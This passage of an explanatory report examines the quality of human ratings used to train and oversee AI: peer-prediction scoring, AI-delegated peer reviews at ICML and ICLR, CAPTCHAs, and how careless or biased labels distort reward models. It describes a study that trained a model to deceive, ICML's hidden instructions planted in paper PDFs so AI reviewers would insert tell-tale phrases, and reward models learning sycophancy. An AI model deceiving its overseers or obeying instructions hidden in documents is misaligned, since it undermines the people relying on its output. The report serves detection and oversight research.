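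Other results are more encouraging. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Jurca and colleagues, 2014) reports that a peer-based bonus corrected biases that workers shared and increased accuracy by up to 80%. Lehmann's review describes two trials of a related rule, one for peer grading in a real class and one with online workers. Both found small but significant improvements. The review also describes an experiment by Baillon and colleagues that explained the rewards fully to participants. People whose pay depended on others' answers did more unpaid work to inform themselves than people on flat pay, but less than people whose pay depended on the true answer.

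Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such rules and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. One problem is that many experiments told people that honesty would earn them the most without explaining the rule. This announcement works surprisingly well by itself. In one study, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. Among those told that honesty would earn them the most, the hypothetical figure was 47%. Such experiments therefore test the announcement rather than the rule. The announcement may also be false, because honesty earns the most only if other people are honest too.

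### Peer prediction for preference data

*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts the subtraction rule to comparisons like those used to train reward models. Suppose a rater says reply X is better than reply Y. One other person has compared a third reply, Z, with Y, and another has compared Z with X. If X really is better than Y, Z should beat Y more often than it beats X. The rater gains 2 points if Z beat Y but lost to X, loses 2 points if Z lost to Y but beat X, and otherwise scores zero.

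If Z beats Y 60% of the time and beats X 40% of the time, saying that X is better earns 0.4 points on average, and saying that Y is better loses 0.4. If everyone else picks at random, both answers earn nothing on average.

The proof assumes that replies have a common order of quality and that people make random errors in judging it. If people differ in taste, they can lose points for answering honestly. Suppose reply X is long, Y is short and Z is in between, and 60% of people prefer the shorter of any two replies. The figures for Z are then reversed, so someone who honestly prefers X loses 0.4 points on average and would gain 0.4 by lying. Liu and colleagues see this as a general obstacle to comparing preference annotators with one another, which is one reason they recommend repeating items instead.

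Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction with AI models in place of human raters. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is before and after seeing one of the others. An answer scores

log P(other answer, having seen this one) − log P(other answer)

If one model's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the first answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to predict their answers, not identify which are right.

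The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then trained it further on these scores, which restored most of the truthfulness it had lost. The expert was about 60 times smaller than this model. AI judges that rate answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

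The method's proof concerns whether models report what they believe. If most of them learned the same false belief from similar training data, an answer that repeats it helps predict the other models' answers and earns a high score. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of models can make up for differences in what the models believe, but a larger pool would not correct an error that nearly all of them share.

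## Raters who pass the work to AI

People who must give ratings to gain access can have an AI write them without telling anyone, unlike the researchers in the experiments with deceptive models, who used AI raters openly. A student who must grade five essays to see their own grade mainly wants the grade, and a chatbot can write five marks with comments in less time than the student would take to read one essay.

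Delegating to AI changes the earlier calculation of when care is worth the effort. In the essay example, careless graders failed the check on a test essay 40% of the time and attentive ones 20%. If a chatbot fails only 10% of the time, a student who delegates saves an hour and is also more likely to pass. A harsher penalty for failing would then make delegation more attractive.

The usual screens don't help much either, because they look for rushed, repetitive or contradictory answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that suspected AI answers to a survey were longer and more detailed than the others. Suppose that of 1,000 raters, 100 are careless and 100 delegate to AI, and a screen flags 80% of the careless raters, 5% of the attentive ones and none who delegate. Removing the flagged raters cuts the careless share from 10% to 2.3% but raises the share who delegate from 10% to 11.4%.

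### What ICML caught

Delegation is hard to measure, as ICML 2026 shows. Each paper had to supply a reviewer, and reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned AI models altogether. The other, according to ICML, let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they were fine with either policy.

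To enforce the ban, ICML randomly chose two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. In the paper's PDF, it hid an instruction for any AI model reading it to include both phrases in the review. It then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was pointing out the hidden instruction.

ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people and deleted those reviews. Of these people, 398 were reviewing on behalf of submitted papers, and ICML rejected all 497 papers tied to them. At its usual acceptance rate of about 27%, ICML would have accepted around 130 of those papers. The comparable number at CVPR in 2025 was 19.

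Required reviewers made up 79% of the people caught. ICML's post doesn't say what share of all reviewers were required to review, so we can't tell whether required reviewers passed the work to AI more often than the others.

Only 51 people had more than half of their reviews flagged. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each, and in ICML's tests most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. At an 80% rate, someone who pasted all five papers into a model would have a 94% chance of getting at least three reviews flagged. So most of the people caught probably delegated only some of their reviews this way.

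### Why false flags were so unlikely

ICML put the family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban, at 0.0001. Because there were roughly 53,000 reviews, the chance of wrongly flagging a given review has to be far lower.

The dictionary allows about 14 billion pairs of phrases. Suppose every honest review contains eight of the phrases, which makes 28 pairs. The chance that one of these is the pair ICML drew for that paper is 28 in 14 billion, or about 1 in 500 million. Over 53,000 reviews, the chance of any false match is about 1 in 10,000, the same as ICML's figure.

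The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that a detector based on writing style can repeatedly accuse the same honest person if that person writes like a chatbot. Random phrases avoid this because the organizers draw them without regard to how anyone writes.

A single random phrase may not be rare enough, though. In one version that Rao and colleagues tested, the model was told to cite an invented paper, whose surname and year came from 109,989 possible combinations. To keep the chance of any false flag among 10,000 reviews below 5%, the standard correction requires each match to have a probability below 1 in 200,000, so even an exact match would not be enough to flag a review. Rao and colleagues devised a less conservative test, which produced no false flags in over 10,000 reviews.

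### What the 795 reviews don't count

ICML says its method may catch only the most careless uses of AI, in which someone gives a model the PDF and pastes its answer straight into the review form. It can miss reviews that people reworded, and some models ignore the hidden text. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. The organizers add that they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A flagged review may be accurate, and the method would not flag a careless reviewer who wrote two vague sentences without AI.

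Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report two other measures of AI use at the same conference:

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using AI in an anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that a detector did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The survey probably understates AI use under the ban. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, the organizers had excluded the reviewers they caught breaking it, and the best reviewers were overrepresented (though adjusting for that hardly changed the result). The detector may overstate forbidden use, because the ban still allowed ordinary grammar checkers. The detector's figures come from 1,000 reviews by people ICML had randomly assigned to a policy, so the ban itself seems to have made a difference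 of about 13 percentage points.

Much of this use left the judgment to the reviewer. Among reviewers who used AI under either policy, 74% had it polish their writing and 67% had it help them understand the paper. The limited-use policy forbade using AI to draft an outline or parts of the review, which 16% of reviewers under that policy admitted doing, and to identify strengths or weaknesses, which 15% admitted. Reviewers who thought they might have gone too far often blamed their workload or unclear rules. One said that AI may sometimes have changed their final judgment.

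ICML's random assignment also makes it possible to compare outcomes. Papers whose reviewers were all under the ban had an average score of 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.32 for the others, and almost the same share were accepted (27.0% and 26.5%). But both policies forbade reviewers to let AI judge the papers, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of using AI to polish reviews and help with reading. Also, only about one review in five was written differently because of the ban. If AI use raised a review's score by 0.5 points, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it, but it could easily have missed an increase of 0.1.

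### One review in five at ICLR

ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI to improve their writing but held them responsible for the result. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector classed 15,899 of the published reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Pangram sells the detector, but its error rates on purely human text seem to be very low. On ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled about 1 human review in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. It caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and flagged no human ones, although Pangram may have trained it on some of the human reviews in the test.

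The detector was less reliable on reviews that combined human and AI writing. When AI had only polished a human review, the detector labeled it AI-generated 3.1% of the time. Saha and colleagues therefore warn that the 21% may be too high. Polishing alone can't explain much of that figure, because even if AI had polished all the remaining reviews at ICLR, these error rates would still imply that about 19% were fully AI-generated. Reviews in which people supplied the main points and AI expanded them could explain more of it. In the researchers' simulation, such reviews were about four times as long as the original points, and whether they count as human judgment is debatable.

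An error rate of 3% is too high to justify punishing individuals. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, all honestly written and then polished, it would produce about 2,250 false accusations.

ICLR used detectors only to decide which reviews people should look at. According to its retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-generated. If each detector wrongly flags about 3% of polished reviews and their errors are independent, both would wrongly flag only about 0.1% of them. But the errors are probably not independent, because the same features of a review may well cause both detectors to err.

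The area chairs then judged whether the review was poor. In November 2025, ICLR had threatened to reject the papers of reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references. According to the retrospective, which gives no numbers, people who repeatedly write poor reviews will lose their place as reviewers. ICLR's approach spares someone who used AI and checked the result, but it also lets a fully delegated review stand if it looks competent. ICML instead punished people for breaking a promise, however good the review was.

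### CAPTCHAs and survey checks

Software can now also pass many of the checks that are supposed to show that a person is present:

| Check | People who pass | AI that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A varied set of CAPTCHAs (2025) | 71–81% of paid participants' attempts at picture puzzles in 2023 | 42% on average, 50–60% for the strongest models |
| Newly designed CAPTCHAs (2026) | 98.8% | 5.9% for the best model |
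| Standard survey attention checks (2025) | About the same as AI | 99.8% |
| Video attention check | 98% | 17% |

The first row comes from *COGNITION* (2025) and counts only first attempts. Most sites let people try again, and a model that passes 60% of the time has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. The average also combines puzzles that differ widely in difficulty. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that models have little trouble with the older text and picture types, while several other types in *COGNITION* remained hard. *COGNITION* tested the strongest models of 2025, so current ones probably do better.

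*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) shows that designers can still make puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its 5.9% figure comes from testing new puzzles on the models of early 2026, and the older puzzles also worked well when they were new.

Attention checks in surveys were meant to catch people who answer without reading, but AI models read the questions. The 99.8% figure is Westwood's result from 2025. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites it, along with a finding by the survey company CloudResearch that AI passes ordinary checks as well as typical participants do. If people and AI pass equally often, passing is not evidence that a person answered.

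These rates measure what AI can do, but they are weak evidence of how often people use it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the video result, which comes from a study that compared 240 runs of AI agents with people on Prolific, a marketplace for paid survey-takers. Even if everyone who failed had been using such an agent, agents would have made up only about 2.4% of respondents. That figure doesn't count people who watched the video themselves and then asked a chatbot for their other answers.

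Simple copying from AI can be detected from the answers themselves. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors did little better than chance when AI agents imitated an entire respondent. Combining several signs of how the agents behaved across a whole survey scored 0.14 higher than the best existing detector, on the 0.5-to-1 scale used above to compare screens for carelessness. A gate that collects one rating per person doesn't produce the record of behavior that this method needs.

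### When the ratings are meant to oversee AI

Human ratings of AI are useful partly because people can notice mistakes that the AI doesn't. If the rater asks the same model for the rating, that advantage disappears.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Half of the errors are slips that the model can detect when it checks its answers, and half come from false information it also relies on when checking. A careful person catches 80% of each kind of error but wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers. When the model checks its own answers, it catches 90% of the slips and none of the other errors, and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers.

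| Who checks | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of ratings that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A careful person | 20 | 90 | 89% |
| The same model | 55 | 18 | 93% |
| Both, rejecting an answer if either objects | 11 | 106 | 88% |

The model is more accurate than the person overall and would probably also do better on test items, but it misses nearly three times as many errors. A developer who adds human raters to the model's own check would expect the two together to miss 11 errors. If the raters secretly paste the answers into the same model, the two checks will still miss 55. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to approve the false beliefs.

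Using a different model would help if it made different errors. But AI graders of programming assignments agreed more closely with one another than with teachers, so different models may share many errors. The developer can't correct for these errors without knowing which model each rater used.

An AI rater may also be biased toward AI writing. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites research by Laurito and colleagues that found AI models can prefer text written by other AI models. The AI judge in the study of user feedback on chatbots also tended to favor style over substance.

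The conference data differ slightly in that AI reviews are generous. Emi found that the more AI text a review contained, the higher the score it gave. Rao and colleagues cite a similar pattern at ICLR 2024, where at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. AI may not be the cause of the higher scores, since people may be more willing to delegate when they already like a paper.

Emi found no general preference for AI-written papers. Papers with more AI text got lower scores, perhaps because they were worse. Testing for a preference would require checking whether their scores dropped less in AI reviews than in human reviews, but the published averages don't separate the two.

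### When AI is the better rater

Someone who rates only to gain access may be less careful than the person in the example. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could identify some such flaws. A review delegated to AI may well be more accurate than one that a person rushed through in ten minutes.

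King and Worthington found that AI can also write better reviews than careful people. They used 134 reviews of 124 papers by university researchers, which paid experts had written to help the authors improve their drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers, in one version with only the instructions that the experts had received. The AI reviews did better on every measure, contained no invented sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

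The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5. King and Worthington chose it because it came from a different company than the AI reviewer. To test whether it favored AI style, they rewrote the human reviews in that style. Former journal editors who judged a sample without knowing which reviews were AI-written also preferred the AI's. This makes it unlikely that the result comes only from AI favoring AI writing. But the study didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if everyone relied on AI reviews.

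Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Secret delegation can still do harm. King and Worthington knew which model wrote each review, gave it the whole paper and compared its review with a separate human one. If three reviewers secretly submit the same model's opinion, the conference will mistake it for agreement among three people. The conference could have run the model once itself, at little cost and with a prompt it had tested, and left the reviewers to add what the model missed.

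Some conferences now openly use AI in peer review. In 2026, AAAI, a large AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents supported some kind of trial of such reviews at ICML. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS is randomly assigning participating reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, use a built-in assistant freely, or use it with more guidance. Random assignment should help show how the assistant affects reviews, although reviewers can still use another chatbot.

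## How much careless rating training and oversight can bear

No screen removes every careless rater, so anyone using required ratings has to know how many bad ratings they can tolerate. A large share of random errors can do less harm than a small share of errors that all favor the same kind of answer.

### Random clicking

Suppose people compare pairs of chatbot replies, and a share c of the answers are coin tosses. If attentive people prefer reply A with probability p, the share of answers that favor A will be

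p′ = (1 − c)p + c/2

As with random votes on Chatbot Arena, the same reply stays ahead, but its margin over 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − c.

At the medical school, about a third of the students seemed to have filled in the form without paying attention. If a third of ratings are random (c = 0.33), a 60% preference for A looks like 56.7%, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6.7. For preferences near an even split, the number of ratings needed to detect a lead grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − c)², which is 2.2 here. To get a 95% margin of error as small as A's lead, a developer would need about 96 ratings if everyone is attentive, or 214 if a third of the ratings are random.

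Even perfect screening would save only part of this. If the developer could remove exactly the random third, they would still have to collect 143 ratings to keep 96. Imperfect screening saves less. The screen in the earlier example excluded 125 of 1,000 raters and cut the careless share from 10% to 2.3%. The remaining 875 raters can detect a small margin about as well as 835 attentive raters could, compared with 810 for the original 1,000. So if the errors are random, the gain from screening hardly justifies wrongly flagging attentive raters.

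Random clicking also affects a reward model's scores. The usual formula for fitting them, known as the Bradley–Terry formula, turns preferences into score differences:

score difference = log(p′ / (1 − p′))

| Attentive people who prefer A | A's lead in score | Share favoring A with a third random | A's lead in score with a third random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 67% | 0.70 |
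| 90% | 2.20 | 77% | 1.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 83% | 1.57 |

The replies stay in the same order, but large leads shrink more than small ones. However bad reply B is, at most 83.5% of the answers can favor A, so A's lead can't exceed 1.62. A dangerous reply may then score only slightly below a clumsy one, and multiplying all the scores by the same number wouldn't fix this.

People who are careless only about close calls do less damage. Liu and colleagues, in their work on golden questions, also describe a rater whose effort, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the difference in score between two replies. At an effort of 0.67, a 60% preference again looks like 57%, but a 99% preference falls only to 96%, because even a lazy rater notices an obviously bad reply. A developer can tell the two kinds of carelessness apart only by checking how often people get obvious pairs wrong.

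### Errors that lean one way

If the app puts the replies in random positions, someone who always taps the left-hand reply does about as much harm as someone who chooses by tossing a coin. If a new model's replies always appear on the left, the same habit favors that model. Random positions don't help when people always pick the longer or more flattering reply.

Suppose 53% of attentive people prefer the shorter of two replies, but 10% of all raters tap the longer one without reading. The shorter reply then gets 0.9 × 53%, or 47.7%, and loses. If that 10% had chosen at random instead, the shorter reply would have got 52.7% and won. Collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more likely and the developer more confident in it. The longer reply gets a majority about two times in three with 100 ratings, 92% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

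Raters who always pick the longer reply reverse a majority preference for the shorter one once their share of all raters exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the share of attentive raters who prefer the shorter reply. Reversing a 53% preference takes 6% of raters, a 60% preference takes 17%, and a 75% preference takes a third.

Raters who pay attention to the replies can still be biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers judgments that shift with the rater's state. If a share f of ratings shift by δ, the overall preference moves from p to p + fδ. In the paper's example, it moves from 50% to 53%.

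Training can magnify even a slight preference in the ratings. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard theory, in which reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(r/β), apart from a constant, where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If raters prefer one reply to another 53% of the time, its score is 0.12 higher. With β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the favored reply over the other by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A model that was equally likely to write either reply would end up writing the favored one 77% of the time.

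Real reward models seem to exaggerate such leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that certain superficial features of replies had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. The thumbs-up data that OpenAI linked to ChatGPT's sycophancy may have leaned similarly.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

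Researchers test how many errors training can tolerate by changing some of the labels in existing preference data. None of these experiments used required ratings. Most flip labels, so that the rejected reply becomes the preferred one. A random click picks the wrong reply only half the time, so flipping 10% of labels corresponds to 20% of ratings being random clicks.

Early results seemed to conflict, perhaps partly because the studies measured different things. A 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin found reward models fairly robust until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. Gao, Alon and Metzler reported the same year that flipping 10% more labels could lower a language model's win rate by 30%.

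Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half of 160,800 labels in a public dataset from Anthropic and trained two small reward models on the results. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 points. But the average score lead of preferred replies over rejected ones halved once 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one. Random clicking would flip that many labels if it produced about 33% and 65% of the ratings, respectively. We expect accuracy to hold up better because it depends only on which reply scores higher, not on the size of the lead.

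Wu then had each version of the smaller model pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged the picks with the version trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as errors increased, and disappeared when half the labels were flipped. Even the version trained on half-flipped labels gave its picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from. Rising reward scores are no evidence that the reward model is good, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be above the highest of 8 even if the scores are meaningless.

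Random errors can also introduce a systematic bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. The model relied more on length as the labels became less informative about quality.

Errors on close calls did the most damage. When Wu flipped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model disagreed with its original version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the flipped labels were chosen at random. However, flipping every close label is closer to a consistent bias than to carelessness, because people who can't decide between two replies would still get about half of these pairs right.

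More data should help with random errors, as a larger experiment also suggests. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes errors most likely on close pairs. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the error-free ones. The results still followed the same scaling trend as without errors, though a little less closely. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out.

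In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to random clicking. They used labels for how much better one reply was than another, on a seven-point scale, and replaced some with random points on it. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is better.

| Labels replaced at random | Correct on average | Correct on safety questions |
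| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 48.0% |

With half of the labels random, the safety score fell by less than two points. The researchers suggest this is because safety preferences are clearer, so it's uncertain whether the model would still recognize subtle harm. Small differences in these scores also mean little, because the score for reasoning questions rose from 61.9% to 72.4% when the random share went from 50% to 75%, which can't be a benefit of worse data.

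Moving every label one step up or down the scale had no clear effect, with an average of 84.6%. The steps went up and down equally often, so the errors mostly canceled out. Afsharrad and colleagues call these errors systematic and conclude that their method works despite them, but the result could have been quite different if all the raters had moved one step toward the longer reply.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing random errors with errors that lean one way. It flipped the same share of labels either at random or to favor shorter replies, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with two methods meant to tolerate errors. The table shows how often the trained model favored the reply that people had preferred, where 50% is chance.

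| Method | Errors | None flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| DPO | Favoring short replies | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO | Favoring short replies | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, the paper's own method | Random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| GAPO, the paper's own method | Favoring short replies | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

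Flipping 10% of the labels in favor of short replies damaged ordinary DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to comparisons that look like errors, tolerated random errors well but did worse than chance once 20% of the labels were flipped in favor of short replies. When errors follow a simple rule, Dr.DPO may mistake the honest labels that contradict the rule for errors, much as the Dawid–Skene method did with the attentive minority.

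All the scores start low because the original data aren't clean either. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers and the annotators agreed only 63% of the time in this dataset. Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage. If 20% of those labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% and one that is right 75% of the time scores 65%, so a real difference of 15 points looks like 9.

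### Training that allows for errors

*PORT* (2026) sorts methods for noisy preference data into smoothing, which treats labels as less than certain, filtering and reweighting. A related method corrects the training loss, which is the penalty for disagreeing with a label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a known share ε of flipped labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

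When a third of the clicks are random, ε, the share of labels that are flipped, is 0.165, and the corrected loss is about 1.25 times the ordinary loss minus 0.25 times the loss for the reversed label. On average, this cancels the effect of the flips and restores the scores to their proper size. It doesn't recover the lost information, so the developer still needs about 2.2 times as much data. If half of the labels are flipped, the formula divides by zero. It also assumes that all labels are equally likely to be wrong, which isn't true if people favor longer replies.

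Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate chance of error for each pair. They flipped labels using a formula based on features such as reply length. With 40% of the labels flipped in one dataset, a 1-billion-parameter model was right 98.8% of the time when trained with their method, 58.6% with ordinary DPO, and 56.8% with the corrected loss.

Their method estimated the errors from the replies' lengths alone, but length was also one of the features they had used to choose which labels to flip. Developers who don't know what misleads their raters shouldn't expect such good results.

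The same experiment again shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's replies. With 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate, the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's, fell from 87% to 34%. On a second dataset, the win rate fell only from 67% to 60% and was back at 64% with 40% flipped, so it isn't a very stable measure.

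Methods that tolerate errors can lower performance when there are few errors. In a public health task in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO scored 55.0 without added errors, while the paper's method scored 35.3. With a low level of added errors, DPO scored 45.0 and the paper's method scored 63.9. It is odd that the new method did so much better with worse data, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

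These methods also don't identify the bad labels very well. *Learning Where It Matters* flipped 20% of the labels at random, and only 30% of the labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs that GAPO weighted least. A company therefore shouldn't use such weights to decide which raters to dismiss.

### Vague comments

Some feedback is poor because it is vague. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on written comments about its answers to math problems. In one version the comments sounded like an ordinary user ("That looks right to me"), and in the other like a professional reviewer. Training on the user-style comments raised the model's average score on five math tests from 27.0% to 32.8%, while training on the reviewer-style comments raised it to 35.3%.

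The researchers conclude that cheap user feedback is surprisingly competitive. But an AI model, GPT-5-nano, wrote both kinds of comments together for each answer. So although the user-style comments were vaguer, they were probably based on much the same judgment of whether the answer was right. The experiment didn't test comments from careless people, who might write "looks right to me" under a wrong answer without reading it.

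### The same errors in different uses

How much carelessness is acceptable depends on what the ratings are for:

| Use | Random clicking | Errors that lean one way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk training labels | Weakens the signal, which more data can largely offset | The model learns the lean, however much data there is |
| Ranking models | Models with similar scores change places | Models with the favored style move up |
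| Setting a safety threshold | Pulls average ratings toward the middle, even with unlimited data | Makes the threshold too strict or too lenient |
| Catching rare harmful outputs | Buries real cases under false flags | "Fine" clicks hide real cases |

Careless ratings affect rankings more than training labels because the interesting comparisons are usually close. If attentive voters prefer one model 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400 votes to reduce the margin of error to the size of that model's lead over 50%, or 5,300 if a third of the votes are random. If the other model writes longer answers, the result reverses when just 4% of voters always pick the longer one.

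A safety threshold has the same weakness as the cut-off for notes on Community Notes, because it depends on how high the ratings are as well as their order. Say a filter blocks requests with an average harm rating of at least 75 out of 100, and attentive people would rate a request 80. If a third of the ratings are random, with an average of 50, the request gets about 70 and passes. The developer could correct the average if they knew how many ratings were random, but not if the careless people were also unusually lenient, as the less consistent raters were in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

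### When one output in 1,000 is harmful

Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and one person checks each output. Attentive people flag 90% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens if a third of the checks are careless.

| Careless checks | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful share of flagged outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
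| None | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A third, always "fine" | 60 | 67 | 47% |
| A third, random | 77 | 16,550 | 0.5% |

When careless people always click "fine", the number of unflagged harmful outputs rises from 10 to 40. The remaining flags are as trustworthy as before, so reviewers have no reason to suspect a problem. When careless people click at random, more of the harmful outputs get flagged, but a reviewer would have to read more than 200 flagged outputs to find one that is harmful.

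Overall accuracy doesn't reveal either problem. Someone who clicks "fine" every time is right 99.9% of the time, slightly more than an attentive person's 99.89%. Checking a person's ordinary ratings also doesn't help much, because someone who checks 100 outputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one.

Having a second person rate each output helps if the operator knows which kind of carelessness to expect. If a third of people always click "fine", acting on a flag from either person catches 84 harmful outputs instead of 60. If that third click at random, the same rule would produce even more false flags, so the operator would have to require both people to flag an output. That leaves about 2,700 false flags and catches only 59 harmful outputs. These figures assume that people make errors independently, which they wouldn't if they all asked the same chatbot.

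Operators can measure how often people miss harmful outputs by giving them test items, which are outputs already known to be harmful. If people flag 60 of 100 test items, the true rate at which they flag harmful outputs is probably between 50% and 70%. Measuring this from ordinary outputs would take far more work, because experts would have to read about 2,500 unflagged outputs to find one harmful output that people missed. Test items work only if people can't recognize them, as on reCAPTCHA.

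### What to measure before using the ratings

The most useful check is to have experts label a random sample of comparisons without seeing the raters' answers. If raters and experts agree on 80% of 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. At least two experts should label each comparison, because raters can't be expected to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other.

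Even a small sample of expert labels can reveal large mistakes. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. Experts labeling a few dozen comparisons would probably have noticed it.

Written explanations are a poor check on ratings because raters can justify a choice they didn't make. Wu asked 50 paid raters to choose between chatbot replies, then sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of 200 such cases, they wrote a justification without reporting the switch.

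The developer should then check whether the errors favor one kind of reply. Suppose experts prefer the longer reply in half of the 400 comparisons, and raters disagree with the experts on 80. If the errors don't depend on length, raters will have picked the longer reply in about 40 of the 80, give or take 9. If they picked it in 60, they favor long replies, and collecting more ratings from them will make the problem worse. The same test works for a bias toward a particular position, flattery or a default answer.

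Agreement is also worth checking separately within groups of raters and items, such as languages, topics and safety questions. An overall agreement of 80% could mean 85% on ordinary questions but 50% on a few safety questions. Splitting 400 comparisons into eight equal groups leaves only 50 in each, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Experts should therefore label extra items from the groups where errors matter most.

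Finally, the developer can repeat the analysis or training without the suspect raters. They should also repeat it with the same number of raters removed at random, since having less data can change the results too. *RLTHF* (2025) made a similar comparison with individual labels. It reversed the labels that differed from a model's, which were 25% of one dataset and 20% of another, and trained models on both the original and the altered labels. The models trained on the altered labels improved more, which suggests that the reversals fixed more errors than they created, though some of the reversed labels may have been right.

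If removing the suspect raters changes the results, the expert sample can show which version is more accurate. The sample should include items that people disagree about, in case the screen has removed people with minority views.
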